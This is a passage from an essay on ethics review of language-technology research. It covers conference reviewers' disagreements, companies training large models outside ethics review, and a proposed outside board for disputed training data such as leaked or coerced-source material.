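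*On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021) emphasises what gatekeepers such as conference reviewers may overlook: academic freedom, the variety of legal and ethical norms within and between countries, and the danger of moralism. In 2019, for example, France made some kinds of algorithmic analysis of judges' decisions a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, while researchers in China were openly predicting court sentences. Reviewers from a few countries may therefore be poor judges of what is acceptable everywhere. But academic freedom mainly protects researchers from interference, and it doesn't justify exposing other people to harm. Research ethicists at CISPA, a German centre for computer security, treat ethical responsibility as part of academic freedom and point out that research often affects people who never participated in it.

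Committee members can also disagree without realising why. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes conference reviewers who could not agree on whether a paper was ethical. Some may have been weighing benefits and harms while others were asking whether the researchers had violated anyone's rights. On the Gab data, reviewers weighing benefits and harms might approve a study because it would probably hurt nobody, while reviewers concerned with rights might refuse because the users never agreed to it. More facts about the study would not settle that dispute, so a committee should say which kind of reason it relied on.

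Companies that train large models often fall outside all these arrangements. Conferences review papers only after the research is done, and companies need not submit any. A university board may let a project that uses leaked data go ahead because it has no "human subjects", as happened in one case that Thomas and colleagues studied. Ienca wants ethics committees to judge such projects instead of the researchers themselves, and suggests writing this into the law on human research. The argument against letting researchers judge their own projects is stronger when a company hopes to sell the result.

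An outside board could not review every disputed web page, so developers would have to settle minor cases under their own published rules. The board could decide serious cases, such as those involving data from coerced medical experiments or prisoners' calls, if it had access to the provenance records and included people the victims chose. A state prison system could make the board's approval a condition of its contract with Securus. The board would have no similar power over Unit 8200, which builds its models for its own use.
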